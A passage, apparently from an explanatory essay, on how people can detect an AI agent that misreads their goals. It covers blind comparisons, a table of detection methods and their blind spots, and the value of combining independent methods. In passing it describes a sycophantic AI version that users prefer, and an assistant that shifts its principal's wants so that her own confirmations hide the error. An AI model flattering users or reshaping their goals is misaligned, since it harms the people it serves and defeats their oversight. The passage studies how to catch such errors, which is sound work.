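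Blinding also works for whole projects. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists judged 280 pieces of AI-assisted research without knowing how much human oversight each had. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that their judgments were right.

Hiding the source removes one bias but not the principal's other limits. Participants in Project Deal compared results blind and still barely favoured the stronger bargainer. When Ibrahim's team offered people three unlabelled versions of an AI, more than half chose the sycophantic one. A blind comparison exposes a misread goal only if the options differ in a way the principal can see and connect with what she wants. Comparing two hotels on the same hill, or two photographs of terraces, would not have revealed the misreading to her.

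### Errors that get past every method

| Method | Hidden errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking later | Claims that events disprove | Losses that show only beside an alternative |
| Asking what happened | Skipped steps and specific results | Anything the questions leave out |
| Goals fixed in advance | Common misreadings of the goals tested | A misreading of one person with a different goal |
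| Cases that separate readings | Wrong weights on known features | A feature that nobody included |
| Stated goals and predictions | Assumptions the principal knows to be wrong | A correct statement that the agent doesn't act on |
| A critic's help | Errors of fact and reasoning, overlooked risks | A misreading that the critic shares |
| Blind comparison | Errors hidden by a recommendation or a lack of alternatives | Differences the principal can't see |

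As with raters, using several methods helps most when they miss different misreadings. Suppose three methods each catch half of all hidden misreadings. If their failures are independent, only one misreading in eight goes undetected. If all three depend on somebody mentioning the father, they catch the same half, so half still go undetected.

A misreading is hardest to find when what matters never comes up. The woman may not think to mention her evenings, and a tester or critic who has never met her has no reason to ask. If she can't put what she wants into words, she can't correct a written version of it, but her choices between real options may still reveal it.

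Some harm is invisible even when everyone knows the goal, as with the debriefed burns patients. A randomised trial can measure this harm on average but can't identify the patients affected. If an agent chose a treatment because it misread what one patient cared about, its mistake could be just as hard to detect when the consequences looked like bad luck.

A difficulty remains when an agent has changed what its principal wants. Once the woman has come to enjoy sightseeing, she will sincerely confirm the assistant's statement of her goals, and the assistant will predict her choices well. A note she wrote before the first trip would show that her goals had changed, but not whether the change was good for her.
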